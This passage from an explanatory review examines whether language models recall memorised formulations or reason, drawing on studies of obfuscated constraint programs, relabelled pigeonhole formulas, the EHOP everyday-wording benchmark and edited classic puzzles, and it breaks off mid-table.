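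The follow-up study *Streamliners for Answer Set Programming* (Voboril, Gebser and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how candidates perform before selection. It used five newer language models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, on three problems in another modelling language. Of the candidates, 52% sped up the solver on at least one small instance, 19% had syntax errors, 9% excluded every solution in all the small instances, and 8% did so in some of them. The remaining 12% were harmless but did not speed up the solver.

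One of the three constraints selected for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, was only a comment. It had no effect on the solver, but random variation in running times had apparently made it look better than the real constraints.

A more impressive constraint for the same puzzle prevented the solver from moving disks that had already reached their final positions. The researchers knew of no Towers of Hanoi program that a language model could have copied this from, though similar ideas exist in programs for stacking blocks. The model seems to have adapted a known technique to a related problem.

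Each run of the follow-up produced roughly 50 to 145 candidates, so the selected constraints are a poor guide to the typical one. If obfuscation had reduced the share of useful candidates from 52% to 10%, a run with 50 independent candidates would still have a 99.5% chance of including a useful one. The original StreamLLM results fell under obfuscation even though selection can hide such a decline, so obfuscation may have affected the language models' typical proposals more than the final savings suggest.

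But testing alone doesn't explain the good results. Voboril and colleagues also took the best constraints from an older system that builds candidates by combining simple patterns, and used the small instances to choose which to keep. The chosen constraints cut solving time by 17% on car sequencing and 21% on social golfers, far less than StreamLLM's best runs did. The comparison is rough because the older system was designed for a different modelling language, but it suggests that language models propose better candidates than a mechanical search.

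A clearer test of recall would compare the proposals themselves. Researchers could record every proposal for the golfers, the zoo animals and the `id8` version, translate the names back, and count how often the same constraints appear. If published constraints were common for the golfers but rare for the animals, that would suggest recall even if the final savings were equal.

### Why meaningless names can hurt

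The loss of meaningful names explains the lower savings under obfuscation more simply than a failure of recall does. From a name such as `Week`, a reader can infer that the values have an order and that something happens in each of them. A person improving a program with names such as `id8` would have to work this out from the constraints. Voboril and colleagues make the same comparison with human experts, who also use the meaning of the names.

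Research on ordinary computer programs supports both explanations. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) renamed the parts of Python programs and asked language models to summarise them. GPT-4o's summaries of a set of realistic programs scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 without them. In one case, it identified a Minesweeper game from the original names, but without them it could only describe line by line how the program updated a grid. Renaming surely didn't remove GPT-4o's knowledge of Minesweeper, but it did remove the main clue to the code's purpose.

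The researchers also asked language models to predict the output of 96 coding contest programs with four kinds of replacement names. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Names in the program | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Strings that look almost alike | 68.7 | 56.4 |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 72.1 | 63.9 |
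| Misleading names | 82.3 | 75.5 |

Of the four replacements, misleading names did the least damage and lookalike strings the most. All four should have done similar damage if the original names mattered only because they triggered recall, so part of the problem must be keeping the variables apart, which has nothing to do with recall.

Le and colleagues did, however, find some recall of memorised answers. They gave the programs new inputs for which the old output was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick still predicted the old output for nine contest programs with their original names, five with lookalike names and three with misleading names. These cases are clear signs that familiar names can bring back a memorised answer, but they are few. The count also misses any cases in the main test where a remembered answer happened to be correct.

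Planning research shows similar losses. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with the usual names and 152 with obfuscated names. Losses can also be severe in systems that test the model's output. *GenePlan* (2026), which has a language model write and improve planning programs, reports that removing names from the problem files made it much harder to get a working program.

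Even a mechanical change needs checking, because an obfuscated file can still reveal the problem. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a well-known problem about stacking blocks and replaces names such as `stack` with `act3`. But the file in its published prompt starts with a comment that calls it a blocks planning domain, and the domain is named `mystery-blocks`. A language model could therefore identify the problem without recognising its structure.

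### Too many pigeons

Logic formulas allow a purer test because their variables are often just numbers, so renaming them removes no English meaning. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, used the pigeonhole formula, which encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes.

With three pigeons and two holes, the formula has six variables. Variable 1 means that the first pigeon is in the first hole, and variable 2 means that it is in the second. Variables 3 and 4 do the same for the second pigeon, and 5 and 6 for the third. Each line below is a clause, which requires at least one of its two entries to be true. A minus sign means "not". The version on the right is the same formula after relabelling and shuffling.

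```
Usual order        Relabelled and shuffled

 1  2              -2 -6
 3  4               1  4
 5  6              -5 -3
-1 -3              -4 -2
-1 -5               5  2
-3 -5              -1 -3
-2 -4              -6 -4
-2 -6               3  6
-4 -6              -5 -1
```

On the left, the first three clauses require every pigeon to have a hole. The next three prevent any two pigeons from sharing the first hole, and the last three do the same for the second. Together, the nine clauses are unsatisfiable.

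The version on the right replaces the numbers 1 to 6 with 4, 1, 6, 3, 2 and 5, and reorders the clauses and the entries within them. Any assignment that satisfied one version would satisfy the other after translating the numbers, so both are unsatisfiable. Verma also proves that the change doesn't affect the length of the shortest proof of the type that standard solvers build, so by that measure the new version is no harder.

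Verma tested five sizes of the pigeonhole formula, from four pigeons and three holes to eight pigeons and seven holes. Each size had one version in the usual order and 15 relabelled and shuffled versions. The language model had to say whether each formula was satisfiable.

| Language model | Usual order | Relabelled and shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 75 (6.7%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 of 5 (0%) | 5 of 75 (6.7%) |

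Llama 3.3's accuracy collapsed at every size. Llama 4 Maverick's couldn't fall because it was already zero, and its five correct answers were all for the smallest size. Llama 4 did too badly for the test to measure recall, so its results don't show that it was robust to the change.

### What Llama 3.3 might have recognised

Llama 3.3's perfect score in the usual order is surprising because the model tends to call formulas satisfiable when they aren't. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) found that it did so for 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas in the test. In Verma's main experiment, it correctly classified 92% of random satisfiable formulas but only 18% to 38% of the formulas in three other unsatisfiable families. Something about the usual pigeonhole order made it answer "unsatisfiable", and it went back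 to answering "satisfiable" when the order was shuffled.

Llama 3.3 may have seen the standard formula in training and remembered that it was unsatisfiable, but the usual order also makes the formula easier to understand. Each pigeon has consecutive numbers, and the clauses for each hole are together, so a careful reader can work out what they mean and count the pigeons. In the shuffled version, the reader first has to discover which numbers belong to the same pigeon. Seeing the pattern matters a great deal because a person who spots it can answer at once, while solvers need very long proofs for large pigeonhole formulas.

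Clause order can affect a language model's accuracy even when there is no well-known text to remember. Es-sebbani and colleagues generated their formulas with a program and found that shuffling the clauses significantly changed accuracy in every family of formulas, and improved it in one.

Verma tried to test recognition directly with 48 satisfiable formulas that looked like the pigeonhole formula. A language model that recognised the pattern and answered from memory should call most of them unsatisfiable. Llama 3.3 called nine of them unsatisfiable, compared with one of 48 random formulas of the same size and density. The difference is probably real, but Llama 3.3 still judged most of the lookalikes correctly. Llama 4 Maverick made this error only about two percentage points more often on the lookalikes than on the random formulas.

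Verma had decided that a general recognition effect would require a difference of at least 25 points in at least two of five language models. Only two of the five completed the test, and neither reached that threshold. The relabelling result also rests on only five basic formulas, because the 15 versions of each are not independent. Even when all five change in the same direction, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.0625, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff.

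Verma therefore concludes only that verdicts can depend on the surface form, and that this varies between language models. This caution seems right, because although Llama 3.3 probably recognised something, the experiment can't distinguish a remembered answer from a pattern that was easier to see in the usual order.

### Separating names, meaning and order

The StreamLLM and pigeonhole tests remove different things from the text, so their results shouldn't be added together as two cases of failed recall.

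| Change | Familiar names | English meaning | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golfers to zoo animals | Removed | Replaced | Kept | About the same |
| Golfers to `id8` | Removed | Removed | Kept | Worse on average |
| Pigeonhole formula shuffled | Numbers reassigned | None to begin with | Changed | Llama 3.3 collapsed |

In the StreamLLM test, replacing the familiar names did little harm as long as the new names were meaningful, so the loss of meaning explains the `id8` results better than failed recall does. That explanation doesn't work for the pigeonhole formula, whose variables were already numbers. There, the change must have removed either a familiar text or an order that helped Llama 3.3.

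The pigeonhole experiment could distinguish these by changing the numbers and the order separately. Reassigning the numbers while keeping the clauses in their usual groups would disturb a memorised text but leave much of the pattern visible. Researchers could also shuffle the clauses and give the variables names such as `guest2_room1`, which show which variables belong together without mentioning pigeons. If accuracy recovered, Llama 3.3 probably struggled with the shuffled formula because it couldn't see the structure, although it might still recognise the pigeonhole principle once the structure was visible.

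## Graph colouring, knapsack and travelling salesman in everyday wording

The pigeonhole experiment used five basic formulas, and few people would state a problem that way. In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025), Duchnowski and colleagues ran a much larger test in plain English. Their data set, EHOP (Everyday Hard Optimization Problems), covers graph colouring, knapsack and travelling salesman, and presents each instance in eight ways. Some versions change only the story, while others reverse a rule to test whether a language model stops using the familiar method when it no longer fits.

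### Three problems, eight versions

Graph colouring appears here in its optimisation form, where the goal is to colour the nodes of a network with as few colours as possible. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the total weight is limited. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

Each problem has a textbook version and three versions that present the same problem in a different context. In the graph colouring stories, a teacher puts friends in separate groups, a host invites former partners to different parties, and a taekwondo organiser puts opponents in different warm-up rooms. The knapsack stories are about choosing which offers to accept at a lemonade stand, which sights to see in a day in Paris, and which party decorations to buy. In the travelling salesman stories, a worker decides the order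 of daily tasks, someone plans varied exercise, and a UN official seats delegates round a table to keep those with tense relations apart.

The textbook versions never name the problem. Those for knapsack and travelling salesman are already stories, about filling a bag and planning a trip, so for these two problems the experiment compares a famous story with unfamiliar ones.

Each of the four versions also appears with its rules reversed, making eight. The data set has 450 randomly generated instances and 400 chosen to be hard, each written in all eight versions, for a total of 6,800 descriptions. The graphs have four to nine nodes, the trips have four to nine cities, and the knapsack problems have up to 24 items to choose from. A program drew the numbers at random, so a language model could usefully recall only a method or a formulation, as with fresh Sudoku grids.

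### How reversing a rule can keep the best answer

When Duchnowski and colleagues inverted a problem's rule, they also changed its data so that the best answer stayed the same or followed directly from the original answer. They did this because a variant that was simply harder would be a poor test.

For colouring, the new rule is that *unconnected* nodes must have different colours. The researchers also replace the graph with its complement, which connects exactly the pairs that the original leaves unconnected. Their smallest example has four nodes:

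| Version | Pairs listed in the text | Rule | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 are connected | Connected nodes get different colours | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Student groups | 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 are friends | Friends go to different groups | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Inverted textbook | 1–2, 3–4 are connected | Unconnected nodes get different colours | 1, 1, 2, 2 |

In every row, nodes or students 1 and 2 are paired, as are 3 and 4. A language model that overlooked the reversal in the last row might answer 1, 2, 1, 2. This is optimal under the usual rule, but it breaks the reversed one by giving the unconnected nodes 1 and 3 the same colour.

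In the inverted knapsack problem, the goal is to find the *least* valuable set of items that weighs at least a certain amount. If the original capacity is C, the new minimum is the total weight of all the items minus C. The best answer is then exactly the items that the original solution leaves behind. For example, with items of 1, 1, 3 and 3 kg and a capacity of 1 kg, the minimum becomes 7 kg.

For the travelling salesman problem, the task is now to find the *longest* trip. The researchers subtract each distance from the largest one and add a small constant. In their four-city example, the largest distance is 15 and the constant is 4, so 8 miles becomes 11 and 3 miles becomes 16. A round trip has four legs, so a trip of length L becomes one of length 76 − L. The lengths of the three possible trips change from 30, 40 and 48 to 46, 36 and 28, which makes the shortest trip the longest.

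These conversions guarantee the same answer, but the converted text may be harder to follow. "No two unconnected nodes have the same color" is awkward, whereas asking for the longest trip instead of the shortest is clear.

### Solving in text and solving with code

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a "thinking" mode. For direct solving, the best-documented set-up is one-shot chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes one example solved step by step and the model writes out its own steps before answering. The example always matched the version being tested, so the prompt for an inverted problem included another inverted problem with its solution.

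In the solver-code set-up, the language model writes a Python program that expresses the instance as an integer linear program, in which the constraints and objective are built from sums of whole-number variables multiplied by fixed numbers. The Gurobi solver finds the best solution, and the language model translates it back into the requested format.

An answer counts only if it is optimal. The table shows GPT-4o's percentages on the random instances, with the three everyday stories averaged.

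| Problem | Method | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Chain of thought | 60.0 | 55.3 | 0.7 |
| Colouring | Solver code | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| Knapsack | Chain of thought | 50.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Knapsack | Solver code | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| Travelling salesman | Chain of thought | 37.3 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Travelling salesman | Solver code | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |

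GPT-4o solved one of 150 instances of inverted colouring. But it lost only 4.7 points when the nodes were described as students, friends or fighters, so whatever method it used on the textbook version mostly still worked with an unfamiliar story.

Duchnowski and colleagues write that textbook problems are easier than the other versions "often by more than 20 percentage points". This is a fair description of the inversions but not of the everyday stories. The random instances give 36 comparisons, covering three problems, three language models outside thinking mode and four methods. Inversion lowered the score by more than 20 points in 14 of them, while everyday wording did so in only two. Everyday wording lowered the score in 32 of the 36, so the effect is probably real, but the median loss was 5.5 points.

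Some of that loss may come from longer prompts. The researchers argue that length can't explain their results because the versions differ little in length, but the differences may be large enough to matter. For a graph with 18 connections, the textbook prompt has 240 words, the student story 272 and the story about former couples 387. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o's scores on these three versions fell as the prompts grew longer, from 60.0% to 57.3% and then 52.0%. Length can't explain the inverted textbook results, though, because those prompts follow the same word-count formula as the originals.

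Everyday wording sometimes helped. On graph colouring, Llama's solver code improved from 14.0% on the textbook version to 34.7% on the everyday versions, mainly because fewer of its programs crashed. The crash rate was 46.7% on the textbook version and 8.7% on the everyday version about students. Qwen3 with thinking mode off gained 16.4 points on everyday colouring when told to think step by step.

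On the hard instances, everyday wording raised the score in 14 of the 36 comparisons. The oddest result was on knapsack, where GPT-4o with chain-of-thought prompting solved 14.7% of the hard textbook instances but 39.3% of the inverted ones. This is hard to explain if language models simply do best on the version they have seen most often. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that the knapsack inversion flips both the objective and the constraint, but they haven't isolated a cause.

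### Why the solver code failed on everyday stories

Everyday wording lowered GPT-4o's scores most when it wrote code, by 43.8 points on colouring and 37.1 on travelling salesman. Failure to recognise the problems doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-4o solved 55.3% of the everyday colouring instances when it answered in text, so it must have understood the stories reasonably well.

GPT-4o's programs for one of the three colouring stories crashed in 98.7% of cases, so the problem there was almost purely technical. The instances of a story differ only in their numbers and lists of pairs, and GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, so it probably repeated one programming mistake 148 times. Without this story, the average loss falls from 43.8 to 38 points, which is still very large.

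The other two stories led to a different kind of error. About half of the answers (46% and 51%) were valid but used too many groups, compared with 14% for the textbook version. GPT-4o had apparently captured the rule about who must be kept apart but often failed to minimise the number of groups. Expressing that objective takes some technique. A common way is to add a yes-or-no variable for each group, force it to "yes" if anyone is in the group, and minimise the number of yeses. A language model that recalls the standard program for colouring recalls this technique as part of it.

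The code format also mattered a great deal. When GPT-4o was asked for a plain file of equations instead of Python, everyday wording lowered its colouring score by only 8 points, and it solved between 98% and 100% of the random knapsack instances in every version, including the everyday and inverted ones. Knapsack needs just one constraint and one objective, both easy to read off the text, so it made little difference whether the story was about a bag, a lemonade stand or Paris.

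Solver code can also fail because the language model has to copy the instance into the program and the result out of it. GPT-4o's code solved fewer than 5% of textbook colouring instances with 12 or 15 nodes. Gurobi easily handles graphs of that size, so the errors must have been in the programs or in the copying.

### Did GPT-4o solve the old problem by mistake?

A language model that relies on a memorised formulation should miss the reversal and solve the familiar problem instead. Duchnowski and colleagues tested this by checking whether GPT-4o's wrong answers to inverted problems would have been optimal under the usual rules. This was true of only 10% of the wrong answers with chain-of-thought prompting and 16% with solver code. The researchers conclude that the model's difficulty is more fundamental than overlooking a word.

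However, these are averages over three very different problems. The share was below 1% for knapsack and travelling salesman, but for colouring it was 28.6% in text and 46.5% with solver code. These percentages understate how often GPT-4o attempted the wrong problem, because they leave out attempts that failed to find the best answer to it. On textbook colouring, its code found the best answer for only 56% of random instances and 60% of hard ones. A program that always ignored the reversal would therefore produce a share of roughly that size, which is not far above 46.5%. Most of the solver-code failures on inverted colouring could well have been attempts at textbook colouring.

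Repeating a stored formulation clearly does not explain the travelling salesman results. GPT-4o almost never returned the shortest trip when the prompt asked for the longest, so it took the change into account and still did worse. It may have had less training in building long trips, which would also be a dependence on training, but a milder one.

### The reversed rule in an everyday story

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 solved more inverted graph colouring problems in everyday wording than in textbook wording, so combining the two changes did not produce the hardest version. GPT-4o solved 0.7% of the inverted textbook instances in text, compared with 47.3% when the inverted problem was about student groups and 26.7% and 14.0% in the other two stories. DeepSeek-R1 solved 38.0% of the inverted textbook instances and between 77% and 87% of the inverted story versions.

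One would expect this if words such as "nodes" and "color" lead models to apply the usual rule, while a story about a teacher doesn't. Models fail in the same way on classic puzzles edited so that the known answer is wrong. But the stories also explain the reversed rule better. The inverted student prompt states that only friends may share a group, repeats this in other words, and explains that the teacher wants the groups to have fun. The textbook prompt states the rule once, with the awkward phrase "no two unconnected nodes". Testing models with the rule rewritten as "two nodes may share a colour only if they are connected" would show how much of the failure comes from the grammar.

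### Telling the model which problem it is

The researchers also gave GPT-4o a hint by stating at the start of the prompt which problem the task resembled, such as graph colouring. They report that the gap between the textbook and the other versions remained in most conditions. With solver code, for example, GPT-4o still did 42.6 points worse on the UN seating story than on the textbook travelling salesman problem.

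In the most encouraging example, GPT-4o with the hint solved the lemonade stand problem in text 18 percentage points more often than the textbook knapsack problem. This is less impressive than it looks, because the hint created the gap by lowering the textbook score from 50% to 34%. The lemonade stand score hardly changed, from 52.7% to 52.0%.

The results for colouring with solver code are much more revealing:

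| Version | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Student groups | 26.0% | 62.7% |
| Inverted textbook | 14.7% | 2.7% |

The name more than doubled the score on the student story, where the standard formulation is correct, and nearly eliminated correct answers on the inverted version, where that formulation is wrong. With 150 instances in each cell, these changes are too large to be due to chance. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o had a stored formulation for graph colouring, which it often failed to recall from the student story but recalled when given the name, whether or not the formulation fitted.

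This is the strongest evidence of recall in the study, although it covers only one language model, one problem and one method. A useful control would be a prompt that describes the structure without naming it, such as by explaining how to count the groups in use. If that prompt improved performance on the student story as much as naming the structure did, without reducing performance on the inverted version, the model could apply the technique without the familiar name.

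### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 in thinking mode, did not do systematically worse when the problems were in everyday wording. The table gives R1's percentages on the random instances.

| Problem | Method | Textbook | Everyday | Inverted textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | Text | 100.0 | 97.1 | 38.0 |
| Colouring | Solver code | 91.3 | 97.1 | 51.3 |
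| Knapsack | Text | 62.7 | 62.5 | 67.3 |
| Knapsack | Solver code | 98.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Travelling salesman | Text | 34.7 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| Travelling salesman | Solver code | 82.0 | 76.5 | 71.3 |

In text, Qwen3's average scores on the everyday wordings were all within 1.4 points of its textbook scores. With solver code, its everyday scores were 2.9 points higher than its textbook scores on graph colouring, but 8.0 points lower on knapsack and 12.2 points lower on travelling salesman.

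Accuracy varied widely between stories, which the averages don't show. R1 solved 80.7% of the knapsack instances in one everyday story and 52.0% in another. With solver code, it solved 92.7% of the travelling salesman instances in one story and 50.0% in another. Duchnowski and colleagues take such differences as a sign that even these models lack a robust way of reasoning.

Many of the swings, though, reflect whether R1 finished in the required format. It gave no readable answer to 65.3% of the textbook travelling salesman instances in text, but every answer it did give was optimal. Its readable answers to all three everyday stories were also optimal, though it gave them less often. Of the 100 failed attempts at direct solving that the researchers read, 93 had reached the output length limit before R1 settled on a solution. R1 tended to check each step two or three times, even on simple instances.

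The story where solver code scored 50.0% had the same pattern. Every failure was a crash or an unreadable response rather than a wrong answer. These failures would disappoint a user just as much, but they are weak evidence of whether R1 understood the problem.

The output limit may also have affected how the researchers classified the knapsack failures. They counted all of R1's failures on the textbook version as valid but suboptimal, and all of its failures on the inverted textbook version as rule violations. Reading unfinished responses as empty lists would produce this pattern, because an empty knapsack is allowed in the textbook version but too light in the inverted one.

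Inverted colouring is the exception, because R1 made real mistakes there. Nearly half of its answers to the textbook wording broke the reversed rule. Qwen3 also did badly, with 34.7% correct, but the rest of its responses were unreadable rather than wrong. Most of them were probably cut off by a limit even tighter than R1's.

### Recognising the base problem

The researchers searched R1's available written reasoning for the name of the base problem or a closely related term and found one in about 70% of cases. The problem's name appeared in about 64% of Qwen3's attempts at writing solver code but only 22% of its attempts in text.

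When asked to solve the problems directly, R1 named graph colouring in 97% of the everyday instances and solved almost all of them. It evidently recognised the problem from its structure, without the familiar words, and recalled a method for solving it. The researchers accept this as a valid strategy, but add that it won't always be available, because many real problems, such as airline scheduling, are not just disguised versions of a single textbook problem.

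On the inverted textbook version, R1 mentioned graph colouring every time but solved only 38.0% of the problems. It often went on to note that the problem was not the standard one, so mentioning colouring wasn't necessarily a mistake.

R1 named the travelling salesman problem in 97% of textbook instances and 46% of everyday ones, and its score fell from 34.7% to 22.7%. It may have finished sooner when it recognised the problem. A direct test would compare its success on everyday instances it named and those it didn't. The paper doesn't report this comparison, although the researchers already have R1's reasoning, which is needed for it.

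### Simple rules that beat GPT-4o

The researchers also compared the language models with greedy rules, which make the choice that looks best at each step and never revise it. For colouring, the rule takes the nodes with the most connections first and gives each node the lowest-numbered colour not used by its neighbours. For knapsack, it packs the items with the highest value per kilogram first. For the travelling salesman, it always goes to the nearest unvisited city.

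Such rules can miss the best answer. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg and the choices are one 6 kg item worth €7 and two 5 kg items worth €5 each. The greedy rule packs the €7 item first because it has the highest value per kilogram, and then nothing else fits. The two 5 kg items would have fit together and been worth €10.

Nevertheless, the greedy rules solved 98.0% of the random colouring instances, 75.3% of the knapsack instances and 30.7% of the travelling salesman instances. GPT-4o's chain-of-thought scores on the textbook versions were 60.0%, 50.0% and 37.3%. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) also notes this comparison and takes the everyday results as evidence that language models struggle with general reasoning about the real world.

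Duchnowski and colleagues collected the hard instances, which the greedy rules don't solve optimally, to find out whether the language models were also relying on greedy methods. GPT-4o's chain-of-thought scores on these fell to 25.0%, 14.7% and 20.7%. The researchers infer that the language models mostly follow a greedy strategy. That is plausible, but the solved example in the prompt also used a greedy method, so GPT-4o may only have been following instructions.

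GPT-4o also followed the method poorly. In 37.3% of its answers to random textbook colouring instances, two connected nodes had the same colour, which a greedy rule never allows. It often answered the textbook version wrongly even though it presumably knew the problem and had just seen a method for it. Its main weakness in direct solving was making mistakes when carrying out many small steps. That weakness affects every version, which limits what the study can show about memorisation.

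DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, solved 98.0% of the hard textbook colouring instances. The greedy rule fails on all of these instances, so the model must have been doing more than applying it.

### How far the results support "reciting"

Duchnowski and colleagues became more cautious as the study grew. On the project page, *EHOP*, they describe tests of only GPT-4o and Llama, and present the results as evidence that language models adapt solutions seen in training "rather than leveraging reasoning abilities". In the later version, which includes R1 and Qwen3, they conclude that language models still depend heavily on their training, but limit the claim about reciting to "at least standard LLMs". *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) cites the study as a sign that language models depend on familiar formulations.

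This reading fits GPT-4o's results on graph colouring well. When the rule was reversed, the model often solved the ordinary problem instead. It did much better on the reversed rule without the textbook vocabulary, and it wrote better or worse code depending on whether the name "graph colouring" suited the task. None of these findings held for knapsack, where inversion and everyday wording made little difference to GPT-4o on the random instances and inversion helped on the hard ones.

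The small drop in direct-solving performance under everyday wording is weaker evidence for either memorisation or reasoning. It rules out dependence on the exact textbook words, but GPT-4o could have handled the stories by recognising the problems behind them, as R1 visibly did. The researchers did not test people, whose performance can also depend on wording.

### Graph colouring with newer models

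The four language models in EHOP came out in 2024 and early 2025 and have since been replaced, but nobody seems to have published a rerun with the models of late 2026. The nearest equivalents are two studies of graph colouring by Heyman and Zylberberg. In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025), they asked models whether graphs of up to eight nodes could be coloured with a fixed number of colours. They worded the task in terms of a graph, cities linked by highways, or friends who don't want to wear the same colour of shirt.

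The wording affected every model's performance, but not in a consistent direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than its average on the version about friends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did worse on that version when a colouring existed and better when none did, which suggests that the story made them more likely to answer "impossible". If unfamiliar stories simply blocked recall, they should have lowered performance more consistently.

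The follow-up, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025), tested newer reasoning models on 500 eight-node graphs, five times in each wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still did worse in the friends wording, where its error rate on colourable graphs was above 20%, compared with above 10% in the mathematical wording. For the best models, the difference between wordings had almost disappeared on graphs of this size. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini made no errors in the mathematical wording and two in 2,500 attempts in the friends wording, while Grok 3 Mini at its high setting made none and five.

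Many of the remaining errors occurred because the models invented connections that weren't in the prompt and then wrongly concluded that no colouring existed. These errors have little to do with recognising the problem. The most common invented connection was between the last two items in the list, nodes 6 and 7 in one wording and George and Heather in the other. Heyman and Zylberberg confirmed that this mattered by building graphs that can be coloured but would become impossible to colour if nodes 6 and 7 were connected. Error rates rose for almost all the models in both wordings. There are traces of the same problem in EHOP. In 20 of the 100 solver-code failures by R1 that the researchers read, R1 had copied the instance incorrectly, often by adding or forgetting connections.

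Language models from 2026 would probably solve most of EHOP's small instances whatever the wording, so a difference between wordings would be hard to detect. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MathConstraint* that GPT-5.5 solved 87.6% of an easier set of combinatorial problems and 66.9% of a harder one. *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (2026) finds that strong models do well on small instances but get worse as the instances grow. EHOP's generator is public, so anyone could produce larger instances in the same eight versions.

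For solver code, the programming language may now be as important as the story. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, asked GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write programs for 100 combinatorial problems and ran them on 4,577 instances. The programs solved 70.2% and 71.6% of the instances correctly when they called the solver from Python, but 52.2% and 54.4% when they used MiniZinc with the same solver. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the models' greater familiarity with the Python tools. A test that changes only a problem's story would miss this additional dependence on training.

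## Classic puzzles edited so that the known answer is wrong

The reverse of a context swap keeps the familiar story and changes a detail so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. Duchnowski and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the rules of optimisation problems. Riddles and brainteasers suit this test because their answers are short and easy to memorise. A language model that gives the old answer is very unlikely to have worked it out from the new text.

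A drop in accuracy alone is weaker evidence of memorisation. Many language models do worse on GSM-Symbolic, a test that changes the names and numbers in school maths problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports that the new versions also contain larger numbers, which by themselves made some models less accurate.

Giving the original answer to an edited puzzle doesn't prove that a model memorised the text. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026), which alters translation puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, notes that an answer contradicting the altered text could come from the published solution or from patterns in widely used languages. For famous riddles, memory is the more likely source, because the original answers are often too strange to guess from the edited text.

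### A river crossing with a bigger boat

Alex (90 kg), Brook (80 kg), Chris (60 kg) and Dusty (40 kg) want to cross a river with 20 kg of supplies, in a boat that carries 100 kg. Only Chris and Dusty are light enough to cross together. They do so, one brings the boat back, Alex crosses, and the other brings it back. Another four crossings take Brook over with the supplies. Chris and Dusty then cross together again, for a total of nine crossings, which is the minimum.

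Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, raised the limit to 300 kg. Everything together weighs 290 kg, so one crossing is enough. In a constraint model, the two versions differ by one number:

```
int: capacity = 100;      % 300 in the edited puzzle
constraint forall(t in TRIPS)(load[t] <= capacity);
solve minimize crossings;
```

A remembered program would therefore work for both versions, and only a remembered answer or plan would mislead a language model.

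When answering in text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave five crossings as the answer. Its response calculated that 290 kg was within the limit, but then stated that the group couldn't go together because the boat could carry only 300 kg. In its plan, Chris and Dusty cross, Dusty returns, Alex and Brook cross, Chris returns, and Chris and Dusty cross again.

Five is neither the correct answer nor the answer to the original puzzle, and Alex and Brook would have been too heavy for the original boat. But the crossings follow the order of the standard solution to another famous puzzle, in which four people must cross a bridge at night with one torch. The model probably recalled that solution, and a test that checked only for "nine" would have missed this. Malek and colleagues describe a similar mix-up in which o1 solved the wrong puzzle about socks.

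The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes an even simpler case, in which a farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for all three. Some language models still proposed five crossings.

### Counting the old answers

Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles so that they became trivial and the known answer was wrong, then tested ten language models. All ten did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. The drop ranged from 13 points for o3 (87.6% to 74.2%) to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79.4% to 17.5%).

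They also read the solutions of eight of the models, looking for remnants of the original puzzle. Their counts add up to about 480 wrong answers. About 45% of these repeated the original solution almost exactly, and another 37% included an assumption or step from the original.

These figures exaggerate how often edited puzzles in general fool language models, because the people who wrote the edits were told to keep only those on which large models still gave the old solution or answer.

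The researchers also retold 64 of the edited puzzles in a new setting. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The puzzle asks whether all the chameleons can become the same colour, and the answer is no. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, which makes the answer yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The retelling replaces the chameleons with football fans who switch teams.

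All nine language models in this comparison scored 5 to 19 points higher on the retold puzzles than on those that kept the familiar wording. The logic was equally trivial in both versions, so that wording seems to have caused some of the failures. The size of the gain is less reliable, because the researchers kept a retelling only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, which probably favoured clearly worded retellings.

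### PHANTOM RECALL

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 edited versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven language models. They report near-perfect accuracy on the originals. Three people graded the six commercial models' answers to the edited versions:

| Language model | Edited puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| o3 | 89 of 149 (59.7%) |
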